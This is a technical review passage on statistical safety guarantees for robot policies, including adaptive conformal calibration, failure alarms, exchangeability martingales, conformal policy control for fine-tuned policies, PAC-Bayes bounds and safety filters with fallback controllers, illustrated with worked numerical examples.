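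For one new user picking up a cup by the lip, the network's own intervals contained the intended motion 52.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% with ACI. The target was 90%. For a user who took very indirect routes to an object, ACI raised coverage from 68.8% to 90.2%. Errors also tended to be larger when the intervals were large. In one reaching task, the average error was 0.014 at inputs the system flagged as uncertain and 0.006 elsewhere.

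Coverage remained below 90% when people with unfamiliar joystick habits labelled a single movement of about 35 steps. At this step size, the published bound on the gap between actual and target coverage is $181/T$, which is above 1 for a run this short and so guarantees nothing. The one-sided version guarantees only 30% coverage.

All these tests replayed recorded movements, so the intended joint velocities were known at every step. A person steering live with a joystick supplies only two numbers, and the system can't check its estimate of the other dimensions without asking the person.

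*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, deals with feedback that arrives only some of the time. An expert watches the robot, occasionally takes over, and answers when the robot asks for help. The robot later retrains on the expert's actions. An error means the expert's action lies outside the interval around the robot's own action.

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the expert gives an action at step $t$, and let $\text{obs}_t$ be 1 if this happens and 0 otherwise. The update becomes

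$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma_t}{p_t}\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha)\,\text{obs}_t .$$

The threshold changes only when feedback arrives. If feedback has a 20% chance of arriving at each step, each update is five times as large, so on average the threshold moves as much as it would with feedback at every step.

For a constant step size and feedback probability, the error rate differs from its target by at most

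$$\frac{B + \gamma/p}{\gamma T} .$$

With $B = 1$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $p = 0.2$, the bound is $105/T$, compared with $101/T$ for constant feedback. Missing four answers out of five seems to loosen the bound so little because it averages over the random times at which feedback arrives. The bound can't hold for every individual run, although Zhao and colleagues state it that way, because in a run where no feedback arrives, the threshold never moves and every prediction may be wrong.

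The proof also assumes that, given what the robot observes, feedback is no more likely after a wrong prediction than after a right one. A supervisor who takes over mainly when the robot is wrong breaks this assumption. The update then counts too many errors, so the intervals grow too wide and the robot asks for help too often. A supervisor who tends to be busy at difficult moments has the opposite effect, which is more dangerous. In the hardware test, the interface prompted the person at random 20% of the time, so those interventions satisfied the assumption by design.

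In tests on Amazon's stock price, reported in an appendix to the 2024 version of *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, errors clustered and coverage depended on the step size. With feedback at 10% of steps and a large step size, a simple forecasting model reached 90.3% coverage. Its longest run of consecutive errors averaged 13, whereas independent errors at the same rate would give a longest run of three or four in about 3,000 steps. With a step size 100 times smaller, the intervals were about a fifth as wide, but coverage fell to 69%.

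In the fifth of 15 episodes of the simulated robot task, the expert changed where a cup should go. With the new method, the expert's interventions rose from about 20% of steps to about 60%. With a rival method based on ensemble disagreement, they stayed near 30%. The share of expert actions outside the new method's intervals peaked at 40% and settled at 20%, compared with 100% and 40% for the ensemble. When the robot's starting position changed instead of the expert's goal, the new method had no clear advantage.

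In a test on a real arm running a diffusion policy, the expert switched from wiping a whiteboard in a straight line to wiping in zigzags. The robot asked for help more often, and after retraining it produced clearer zigzags than policies trained with two of the three rival methods.

The method reset its thresholds at the start of every simulated episode, and each episode had at most 200 steps, so it never ran long enough for the long-run bound to be informative. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite and rely on the measured results instead.

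### Feedback from finished rollouts

The natural feedback for a failure alarm is how each rollout ends. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the alarm threshold only after successful rollouts, since an alarm is false only when the rollout succeeds. If the threshold moved after every rollout and each alarm counted as an error, the total alarm rate would approach 10%. Even a perfect alarm would then catch at most a fifth of the failures of a policy that fails half the time.

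With their step size of 0.05, the false-alarm rate after $N$ successes is within $21/N$ of the target. This bound is 21 percentage points after 100 successes and about 2 after 1,000. If exchangeability holds, split conformal prediction needs only 19 successes for a 5% rate. Recalibrating during use therefore suits a fleet with thousands of rollouts better than a single arm in a laboratory.

Moving the threshold also can't make the score better at separating failures from successes. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded rollouts of four VLAs on small real arms, switching to a new task and its fine-tuned policy without warning. After the switch, a frozen detector had an AUC of 53.6%, close to chance. When they instead refitted the detector's last layer after every rollout, using only that rollout's outcome, the AUC rose to 65.6%. Retraining the whole detector at the switch gave 61.3%,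 even though this method was given the time of the switch.

The threshold guarantee holds while the score is still being learned, but the resulting alarm remains weak. In the earlier illustration with two normal distributions, an alarm with an AUC of 65.6% catches about 24% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate. In simulation, false alarms stayed near the 10% target except when lighting and objects changed together.

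### Detecting that the old calibration no longer applies

A user who prefers a fixed threshold can instead monitor the assumption that rollouts are exchangeable with a conformal test martingale, which is a running bet against that assumption. Each new rollout gets a p-value equal to the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as high as its own, with ties broken at random. If the rollouts are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

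The bettor starts with one unit of wealth and stakes it on the next p-value. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use simple bets, one of which multiplies the wealth by $1.5 - p$. This factor averages 1 when $p$ is evenly spread, so under exchangeability no betting strategy can expect a profit. If scores start to rise, small p-values become common and the wealth grows. Nine p-values of 0.05 in a row multiply it by 28. By Ville's inequality, wealth $M_t$ that starts at 1 satisfies

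$$P\big( M_t \ge c \ \text{ at any time} \big) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

under exchangeability. An alarm at $c = 20$ therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding without cause, however long the robot runs.

When the alarm sounds, the operator may conclude that either something with at most a 5% chance has happened or the scores are no longer exchangeable. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends these martingales for checking whether the assumptions that made a calibrated detector valid still hold. The sensible response is to stop relying on the old threshold's guarantee and collect new calibration rollouts.

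The alarm does not show that the robot is failing more often. Prinster and colleagues describe a model that predicts sepsis in a hospital whose patients become younger. Sepsis is easier to predict in younger patients, but an ordinary martingale may still raise an alarm. The researchers' method reweights the scores to allow for mild changes in the inputs and runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If the reweighted martingale raises an alarm and the second one doesn't, the likely cause is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. This diagnosis requires outcome labels.

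An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean that the world has changed. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of 96 future values, issued at every step, so consecutive forecasts share 95 target values. In simulations with no change, this overlap alone increased the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Overlapping action chunks could cause the same problem on a robot, which is another reason to use one score per rollout.

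They also found that when a model keeps learning, its own monitor can miss a lasting change that is still detectable in the errors of the original frozen model. ACI has a similar effect because it keeps pushing the error rate back to its target. A martingale should therefore monitor the raw scores, computed by a fixed rule from the frozen base policy, rather than the errors that remain after recalibration.

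If the alarm doesn't go off, the operator can conclude even less. Exchangeability implies evenly spread p-values, but *Conformal Blindness* (2026) notes that p-values can be evenly spread even when exchangeability fails. For example, a martingale on scores computed before contact can't detect the invisible oil on the glazed cup.

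## Can data from the base policy certify an improved policy?

A user can change the base policy by fine-tuning its weights or by using a residual policy to add a correction to its actions. Either way, the robot executes a different policy, so rollouts collected with the base policy are no longer exchangeable with future ones.

An alarm threshold set on the base policy's successes can fail on the new policy, whose successful rollouts produce different scores because it moves faster or takes other routes. An upper bound on the base policy's failure rate doesn't apply to the new policy. Applying corrections only where the base policy is uncertain, as Dodeja and colleagues do, doesn't restore calibration, because every training update creates another policy.

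The direct solution is to freeze the finished policy and calibrate again, which takes 19 successful rollouts for a 5% false-alarm rate. But those rollouts mean running an untested policy on a real robot. Data from the base policy would be most useful if they could limit the risk of those first runs.

This change has a helpful feature that a new building or a worn gripper lacks. The world responds to each action as before, and only the probabilities of the actions differ. If the user can compute those probabilities for both policies, old outcomes can be reweighted as in weighted conformal prediction. Let $\ell(x,a)$ be the loss when the robot takes action $a$ in situation $x$, for example 1 for a safety violation and 0 otherwise. Then

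$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[ \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid x)}\, \ell(x,a) \right].$$

An action that the new policy takes eight times as often counts eight times.

If the user estimates the risk of many candidate policies this way and deploys the boldest one that looks safe, the selection favours candidates whose risk the data underestimate by chance. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true violation rate of 12%, and the user tests each in 100 independent attempts. There is a 53% chance that at least one has an observed rate of 6% or less.

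### Clipping the new policy

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026), by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. The base policy serves as a reference whose risk the user already accepts. The robot then runs a compromise between the two policies,

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big( \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\; \beta\, \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid x) \big),$$

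where $\beta$ limits how far the new policy can raise the probability of an action. A very small $\beta$ gives back the base policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

A robot can pick up a glass by its body or by its rim. The base policy chooses the body in 90% of cases and the rim in 10%, so $\pi_{\text{base}} = (0.9, 0.1)$. Fine-tuning has made the robot faster, but it now grasps the rim in 80% of cases, so $\pi_{\text{new}} = (0.2, 0.8)$. The glass slips in 2% of body grasps and 40% of rim grasps. At $\beta = 0.5$, taking the smaller of $\pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\beta\,\pi_{\text{base}}$ for each grasp gives $\min(0.2, 0.45) = 0.2$ for the body and $\min(0.8, 0.05) = 0.05$ for the rim. Dividing by their sum gives $(0.8, 0.2)$, and the risk of a slip is $0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 9.6\%$.

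| $\beta$ | Share of body and rim grasps | Risk | Average draws per action, proposing from base | Average draws per action, proposing from new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 or less | 0.9, 0.1 (base policy) | 5.8% | 1 (at 0.22) | 4.5 (at 0.22) |
| 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 9.6% | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 14.7% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 8 or more | 0.2, 0.8 (new policy) | 32.4% | 8 (at 8) | 1 |

The cap $\beta$ applies before the division, so the final ratio can exceed $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the robot grasps the rim twice as often as the base policy does.

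The last two columns concern rejection sampling, which draws actions from the compromise without computing the sum that normalises it. The robot draws a candidate action from the new policy and accepts it with probability $\min(1, \beta\,\pi_{\text{base}}/\pi_{\text{new}})$, or draws it from the base policy and accepts it with probability $\min(1, \pi_{\text{new}}/(\beta\,\pi_{\text{base}}))$. It repeats this until it accepts a candidate. At $\beta = 0.5$ it accepts every body grasp that the new policy proposes but only one rim grasp in 16. This happens before the arm moves, so a rejection uses only computing time.

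### Choosing the limit from old data

In practice the user doesn't know the two violation rates and has only a list of actions by the base policy with their losses. For each value of $\beta$, calibration example $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i(\beta) = \frac{\pi_\beta(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_i \mid x_i)} .$$

The next action is still unknown, so the method gives it the largest weight $w_{\max}$ that any action could have, and the largest possible loss $B$. A value of $\beta$ passes if

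$$\frac{\sum_i w_i(\beta)\,\ell_i + w_{\max}(\beta)\,B}{\sum_i w_i(\beta) + w_{\max}(\beta)} \le \alpha .$$

The search starts at the smallest $\beta$, moves upwards and stops at the first failure. The robot uses the last value that passed.

Suppose the base policy has made 100 grasps. It grasped the body 90 times and slipped twice, and it grasped the rim 10 times and slipped 4 times. The user tolerates a risk of $\alpha = 10\%$. At $\beta = 0.5$, a body grasp has weight 0.89 and a rim grasp has weight 2. The weighted losses total 9.8, the unknown grasp adds 2, and the weights total 102, so the result is $(9.8 + 2)/102 = 11.5\%$. This exceeds 10%, so $\beta = 0.5$ fails, although its true risk is 9.6%. The largest value that passes is about 0.40, at which the robot grasps the rim one time in six and has a true risk of 8.3%. With 1,000 grasps in the expected proportions, the largest passing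 value rises to 0.52, close to the 0.53 that someone who knew the true slip rates would choose.

The calibration used no outcomes from the new policy, but it depended on the base policy's ten rim grasps. If the base policy had never grasped the rim, its data would contain no information about how often rim grasps slip.

### When more caution can raise the loss

Ordinary conformal risk control needs a monotone loss, one that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. In the glass example, the risk falls steadily as $\beta$ falls. In general it may not, because the base policy can have harmful behaviours that fine-tuning removed. Moving back towards the base policy then restores those behaviours and raises the risk.

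A partial answer is to start the search at the cautious end and choose the boldest setting for which the estimated risk is acceptable both there and at every more cautious setting. *Conformal Policy Control* gives a counterexample showing that this is not enough on its own. In the version below, three rollouts have known losses at four settings, the tolerance is 10% and no loss exceeds 15%.

| | Boldest setting | Second | Third | Most cautious |
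|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout 1 | 15% | 7.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Rollout 2 | 7.5% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Rollout 3 | 7.5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

Two of the three rollouts, picked at random, are used for calibration, and the remaining one is treated as the future rollout. A setting passes if the two calibration losses add up to at most 15%, because the unknown future loss is counted as 15% and the average of all three must not exceed 10%. If rollout 3 is the future one, the losses of rollouts 1 and 2 add up to 22.5% at the second setting and zero at the third, so the search stops at the third setting, where rollout 3 loses 15%. The other two cases end the same way, so the expected loss is 15%, above the 10% tolerance.

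The procedure fails here because exchanging a single rollout changes the chosen setting a lot. The paper therefore requires that each loss change by at most $K$ per unit of the setting $\lambda$, and that exchanging one calibration example change the chosen setting by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Under these conditions, the expected loss is at most $\alpha + K\varepsilon$.

The older repair makes each rollout's loss monotone separately, which is more wasteful than correcting only the average, as this procedure does. In a test on medical question answering, a filter removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. That share can rise when the filter gets stricter, because the filter may also remove true claims. Over 25 random splits, the new procedure kept the loss at or below every target from 0.5% to 10% and retained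 at least as many true claims as the older repair.

### What the theorem promises

For clipped policies the first condition takes care of itself. Raising $\beta$ by 10% changes the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1.1, whatever the environment does, because $\beta$ acts on the policy and not on the loss. Only the stability of the choice remains. With $\hat\beta$ for the chosen limit and $\hat\beta'$ for the limit after exchanging one example, let

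$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{|\hat\beta - \hat\beta'|}{\min(\hat\beta, \hat\beta')} \right].$$

The theorem in *Conformal Policy Control* then gives

$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B - \alpha)\,\varepsilon .$$

The final bound is therefore higher than the user's tolerance. For calibration data like the 100 grasps, exchanging one example changes $\hat\beta$ by about 3% on average. Most exchanges replace one successful body grasp with another and leave $\hat\beta$ unchanged, but losing one of the four rim slips raises it by about a third. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $B = 1$, the bound is about 12.7%. The actual risk for these counts, averaged over the choice of future example, is 9.9%.

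The theorem rests on these assumptions:

1. The base policy's own risk is at most $\alpha$.
2. Losses lie between 0 and $B$.
3. The two policies can take the same actions, so neither gives positive probability to an action that the other rules out.
4. The user can compute both policies' probabilities exactly, and the weights are exact.
5. At least the smallest $\beta$ passes the test.
6. Situations arise with the same frequencies as before.

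The first assumption needs its own evidence. With six slips in 100 grasps, the 95% upper bound on the base policy's risk is 11.5%, so these data don't establish that the risk is below 10%. The guarantee is also marginal, so it can hold even if the robot breaks most thin glasses, as long as they are rare.

Repeated improvement makes the fourth assumption hard to meet. After several rounds, the old data come from several policies, each of which depended on earlier data. The exact weights then require a sum over all orderings of the examples. The published implementation instead treats the past policies as one mixture and takes $w_{\max}$ from a sample of proposed actions. The theorem doesn't cover either approximation.

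### Experiments without a robot

No experiment in the paper controlled a robot. One of its datasets, "Robot Arm Kinematics", is a table of 8,192 rows, each with eight input variables describing an eight-joint arm and the resulting distance of its end point. The learner picks rows to train a regression model that predicts this distance. The "policy" is the rule for picking the next row, and an "action" is a row number.

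That experiment also used two other tables, one of noise from aircraft wing sections and one of medical spending. None of the tables records safety violations, so the researchers invented a constraint under which rows with unusual combinations of inputs were more likely to count as violations. The unconstrained rule tended to pick these rows because the model's predictions were most uncertain there. With a tolerance of 20%, the clipped rule kept violations at the target over ten picks while the prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than with the unconstrained rule.

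In the hardest test, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem modelled on protein design. Without control, more than 80% of proposals became infeasible. Clipping kept the rate at the chosen level and slightly improved the best solutions, but only for tolerances above 60%. A laboratory can discard 60% of its designs, but that level of risk is too high for a robot handling glasses. The experiments contain little about tolerances of 1% or 5% for a policy's actions.

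### Obstacles on a robot

The method suits a robot that makes one decision per attempt, such as choosing a grasp from a single image. Most learned policies differ from this case in three ways.

Many robot policies don't provide convenient action probabilities. A VLA that outputs tokens does, as long as the robot samples its tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. Flow-matching policies require a lot of extra computation to get these probabilities, and diffusion policies have a similar problem. DPPO, a fine-tuning method that Dodeja and colleagues used as a baseline, partly solves this for diffusion policies by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Each step has a simple probability, so the user could compute the ratio of two policies' probabilities over the whole chain of steps. However, this ratio has one factor per denoising step and varies more than the ratio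 for the finished action. The user could also estimate the ratio with a classifier, but *Conformal Policy Control* notes that the estimation error voids the guarantee.

Residual policies can violate the overlap condition. Suppose the base policy always outputs the same action in a given state and the residual policy shifts that action three millimetres to the left. The base policy never took the corrected action, so its data contain no outcomes for that action. The paper suggests enforcing overlap by mixing a little of the base policy into the new one. This doesn't help here, because the corrected action still has probability zero under the base policy. Clipping removes the corrected action entirely, leaving only the base policy.

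A stochastic base policy is better, but only if the spread of its actions is comparable to the size of the correction. If its actions vary around a preferred position with a standard deviation of one millimetre and the correction is three millimetres, the base policy goes that far in that direction in about 1.3 of 1,000 attempts. The user could add noise to the base policy while collecting data, but the noisy version then becomes the reference, and its risk has to be acceptable.

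The third obstacle is the length of a rollout. A loss such as "the glass broke" belongs to the whole rollout $\xi$, so the weight has to compare whole rollouts. The world's responses cancel, and what is left is a product over all $T$ decisions:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\xi)}{P_{\text{base}}(\xi)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t \mid o_t)} .$$

A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a rollout a weight of $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. If the next rollout can have this weight, the calibration test at $\alpha = 5\%$ needs about $19 \times 13{,}800 \approx 262{,}000$ rollouts, even if none contains a violation, because their weights average 1. At two minutes each, collecting them would take about a year of continuous operation. With 1,000 violation-free rollouts, the ratio could be at most about 1.04 per step.

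Treating each step as a separate decision avoids the product but breaks the sixth assumption. What the robot sees at step 50 depends on what it did in the first 49 steps, so it encounters situations at different frequencies under the new policy than under the base policy. Rejecting whole rollouts doesn't work either, because the robot would have to complete a rollout before deciding whether to accept it.

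A cruder compromise needs no probabilities of actions. At the start of each rollout the robot chooses at random between the two policies. If the base policy's risk is 5.8%, the tolerance is 10%, and the user assumes the worst about the new policy, it may run in a share

$$q = \frac{10\% - 5.8\%}{100\% - 5.8\%} \approx 4.5\%$$

of rollouts, or about one in 22. The expected violation rate over all rollouts then stays within 10% even if the new policy always fails. This works for any policy, including a deterministic correction, and it collects the fresh outcomes that an ordinary calibration requires. But it permits failures in the trial runs, so it suits only violations that the user can afford.

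### The base policy as a starting point for a bound

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds use the base policy in another way. They apply to a policy drawn at random from a distribution $P$, and they compare $P$ with a prior distribution $P_0$ that the user fixed before seeing the data. The less training has moved $P$ away from $P_0$, the less $P$ can have adapted to chance patterns in the data.

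*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) introduced the approach for robot controllers, with simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping. If the prior is a random distribution over network weights, it contains hardly any useful controllers, so training has to move far from it and the bound becomes weak. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) took the prior from a policy trained on demonstrations. Their network receives a camera image and a short list of random numbers $z$. Each value of $z$ makes the network behave differently, for example by gripping a mug at another point on the rim. After imitation training, they froze the network and fine-tuned only the mean and spread of $z$.

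The bound needs $N$ training environments drawn independently from the same distribution as future ones, and a cost between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every choice of $P$ satisfies

$$C(P) \;\le\; \hat C(P) + \sqrt{ \frac{ \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) + \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\big) }{2N} } ,$$

where $C$ is the expected cost in new environments, $\hat C$ is the average cost in the training environments, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Take $N = 500$, $\delta = 1\%$, a training cost of 2% and a divergence of 5. The root is $\sqrt{(5 + 8.4)/1000} = 11.6\%$, so the failure rate is at most 13.6%. A tighter form of the bound, which Ren and colleagues use for their results, gives 7.1% for the same numbers.

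Testing the finished policy on fresh data would give a tighter bound. If the policy failed in 10 of 500 new environments, the 99% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be about 4%. PAC-Bayes has the advantage of using the same 500 environments for both training and the guarantee.

| Task (training environments) | Prior, simulated success | Guaranteed success | Simulated success after fine-tuning | Success on a real arm |
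|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs (500) | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Pushing boxes, easy (1,000) | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% | 80%, 87%, 93% |
| Pushing boxes, hard (1,000) | 74.9% | 79.1% | 86.4% | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| Indoor navigation (1,000) | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% | not tested |

The real-arm figures come from three sets of 25 mugs or 15 boxes. On the easy pushing task, two of the three sets fell below the guaranteed rate. Ren and colleagues suspect this was caused by imperfect depth images from the real camera and minor differences in dynamics between the simulation and the real arm. The sets are also small. A policy with a true success rate of 88.8% would succeed on 12 or fewer of the 15 boxes in about 23% of sets. The guarantee covers only environments like those in training, which were all simulated.

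A user with a frozen base policy could build a prior from a residual network with random weights centred on zero. When all the weights are zero, the network makes no correction and the robot follows the base policy. If the prior gives each weight a standard deviation $\sigma$ and training only shifts the means, the divergence is the sum of the squared shifts divided by $2\sigma^2$. Shifting 10,000 weights by a tenth of $\sigma$ each gives a divergence of 50, and with 500 environments the square-root term in the simple bound grows to 24%. To keep the bound tight, the correction network has to be small or training has to change it very little. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a similar pattern for simpler decision problems, where these bounds are most useful if the good policies lie close together.

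The base policy thus provides the prior, but the outcomes in $\hat C(P)$ come from running the fine-tuned policies, which Ren and colleagues did in a simulator. The data must also be independent. The survey points out that typical reinforcement learning violates this requirement, and *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) calls how the data arise central to any meaningful guarantee. Ren and colleagues meet the requirement by counting a whole environment as one data point.

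A newer bound, from *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025), does accept old data. It weights each recorded rollout by the likelihood ratio of the entire rollout, which is again a product of 100 factors. The user can cap large weights at a number $M$. When the data measure rewards that are never negative, capping can only understate the new policy's performance, so the guarantee stays valid but becomes more cautious. If the user recorded failures as losses instead, capping would understate the failures, and the guarantee could become invalid.

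The bound also assumes a finite mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the robot's state hardly depends on where it started. Steady walking plausibly fits this assumption better than assembly, where a part dropped early affects everything afterwards. Zitouni and colleagues report that earlier bounds of this type were too loose to rule anything out on long tasks, and that theirs gave informative values on several simulated control tasks. They did not test their bound on a physical robot.

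### Predicting the new policy's return

Old data can also be used to predict how well the new policy will do from a given starting state. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) construct an interval for the new policy's return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Earlier conformal methods for this problem weighted whole rollouts, which made the weights explode. Gan and colleagues call this the "curse of horizon".

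They avoid it by using only short pieces of the recorded rollouts. From state $s_t$ they take the next $k$ recorded rewards and replace everything after that by a random draw $\tilde G$ from a model of the new policy's return:

$$\tilde G^{(k)}(s_t) = \sum_{h=0}^{k-1} \gamma^h R_{t+h} + \gamma^k\, \tilde G(s_{t+k}) .$$

The conformal score is the distance between this pseudo-return and the model's average prediction. The method resamples the old pieces with weights that correct for the difference between the policies, so that they resemble what the new policy would produce. A ratio of 1.1 per step compounds to a factor of 1.6 over five steps, compared with 13,800 over 100 steps.

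However, the coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of large amounts of data, and it weakens with errors in the model and in the estimated weights. Gan and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley.

The dependence would be worse in many robot tasks, because the only reward comes at the end, when the task succeeds. For most starting points, the $k$ recorded rewards are then all zero, and the pseudo-return is a discounted draw from the model. Calibration then mainly compares the model with itself, as when a classifier's own predictions replace missing labels. A $k$ large enough to reach the end of the rollout brings in the true outcome, but the weights then have to cover the whole rollout again.

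## How could a calibrated score serve as a safety filter?

A failure alarm prevents harm only if something safer takes over when it sounds. A safety filter is a component that checks a controller's proposed actions and replaces the dangerous ones. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) brings many kinds of filter into one framework. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a filter into three parts. A monitor computes a safety margin for the current state and often for the proposed action. A fallback controller supplies a safer action, such as braking or retreating. A switching rule determines which action the robot carries out.

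A calibrated uncertainty score can serve as the safety filter's monitor, with its conformal threshold determining when the filter switches to a fallback. The base policy can stay frozen because the filter acts only on its output. But the score contains no information about the fallback, including whether it can still prevent harm starting from the robot's current state.

### States from which safety is still reachable

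Classical filters get this information from a dynamics model, a set of equations that predict the next state from the current state and action. Suppose a cart drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 25 centimetres to stop, so if it is still moving at that speed 20 centimetres from the wall, no action can prevent the collision.

Reachability analysis computes such points of no return. Let $\ell(s)$ be a margin that is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere, here the distance to the wall. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $f(s,a)$, the value function satisfies

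$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ \ell(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\} .$$

$V$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For the cart at 20 centimetres, the current margin $\ell$ is still positive, but $V$ is already negative. The filter allows the base policy's action if $V$ in the resulting state exceeds a small threshold. Otherwise, the robot takes the action that maximises $V$.

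Control barrier functions correct the action instead of replacing it. An engineer specifies a function $b$ that is at least zero in safe states. For a robot with dynamics $\dot x = f(x) + G(x)u$, the filter chooses the command $u$ closest to the base policy's command $u_{\text{base}}$:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{base}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(x)^{\top} \big( f(x) + G(x)u \big) \ge -c\, b(x) .$$

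The constraint limits how fast $b$ may shrink and stops it from shrinking at all when $b = 0$. If $u$ is the robot's speed towards the wall and $b$ is its distance from the wall, the constraint becomes $u \le c\,b$. With $c = 1$ per second, a robot 20 centimetres from the wall may approach it at no more than 20 centimetres per second.

An uncertainty threshold does not mark a physical limit like the 25-centimetre stopping distance. If the demonstrations include many fast approaches to walls, the view from 20 centimetres is familiar, so the score stays low even though the cart is within the stopping distance. A new poster on the wall may raise the score even while the cart is standing still.

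According to a theorem in *Human-AI Safety* (2024), a filter can work with any fallback controller, even a crude one, as long as the monitor accurately predicts whether that fallback will keep the system safe. To get calibration labels, a user can start the fallback at different moments in test rollouts and record whether it keeps the system safe.

### The error budget

Harm can occur in two ways. The base policy can fail without a timely alarm, or the fallback can fail after an alarm. Therefore

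$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P(\text{base fails})\, P(\text{no timely alarm} \mid \text{base fails}) + P(\text{alarm})\, P(\text{fallback fails} \mid \text{alarm}) .$$

Suppose the base policy would fail in 20 of 100 attempts. The alarm misses 10% of these failures, so it catches 18 and misses 2. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also sounds in 4 of the 80 attempts that would have succeeded. The fallback therefore takes over 22 times and fails in 5% of those cases, which adds an average of 1.1 failures. The overall failure rate is 3.1%, compared with 20% without the filter.

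| Filter | Missed failures | Fallback failures | Interventions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% | 20% |
| The example above | 10% | 5% | 22% | 3.1% |
| Same alarm, weak fallback | 10% | 50% | 22% | 13% |
| Perfect detection of failures, 5% false alarms | 0% | 5% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Only the false-alarm rate is guaranteed (worst case) | 100% | 5% | 4% | 20.2% |

The last row applies to alarms calibrated only on successes. These alarms may miss every failure, and their needless handovers may add a little harm. A useful bound on harm requires calibration on failures and evidence about the fallback.

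Testing the fallback can take more attempts than calibrating the alarm. Nine failures are enough to calibrate the alarm to an average missed-failure rate of at most 10%, and this base policy produces them in about 45 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the fallback fails in less than 5% of handovers, the user needs 59 independent handovers without harm. If the alarm sounds in 22% of attempts, that takes about 268 attempts. These handovers have to start from the states in which the alarm sounds, because a retreat that works from an ordinary starting position may fail when the gripper is already holding a slipping glass.

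Late alarms count toward the first term of the budget. If sensing and switching together take 0.2 seconds, the cart travels another 20 centimetres before it brakes, so the alarm has to sound at least 45 centimetres from the wall. *Physical AI* lists such lead time among the conditions for safe switching, along with a justified recoverable region and rules for returning control to the base policy. A user can build the lead time into calibration by counting, in each failed rollout, only the scores up to the last moment when the fallback would still have worked. Every later alarm then counts as a miss under the missed-failure guarantee.

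Stopping isn't always a sufficient fallback. For autonomous vehicles, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes fail-safe systems that must reach a "minimal-risk condition" within a finite time and remain safe on the way there. The review adds that the logic for handing over control between redundant systems can itself fail, a problem that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect.

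### A fallback that always remains possible

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) removes the second term of the budget by design. One of its examples is a delivery drone that detects obstacles with a neural network. If the network becomes unreliable, landing immediately could be dangerous because the drone may be above a road.

Their controller therefore computes two plans at every step: a task plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan leads to a recovery set, which contains states where the robot can stay safe without the network, such as standing in a field. Both plans must begin with the same action, so if the alarm sounds after that action, the rest of the fallback plan is still feasible.

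In a simulated road crossing, the drone first kept the near side available for landing. It then slowed and switched to the far side once it found a feasible route there. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed came down on the road.

The monitor can use any anomaly score. For calibration, Sinha and colleagues take its value at the first step of each run where the network's error exceeds what the controller can tolerate. With $m$ such faults and a chosen level $\delta$, they prove that

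$$P(\text{unsafe}) \;\le\; \delta + \frac{1}{m+1} + d ,$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between the faults in calibration and those in use. With 39 faults, $\delta = 2.5\%$ and no shift, the bound is 5%. It assumes that every run has a fault. Runs without one are safe by construction, so if only one run in five has a fault, the risk is at most 1%.

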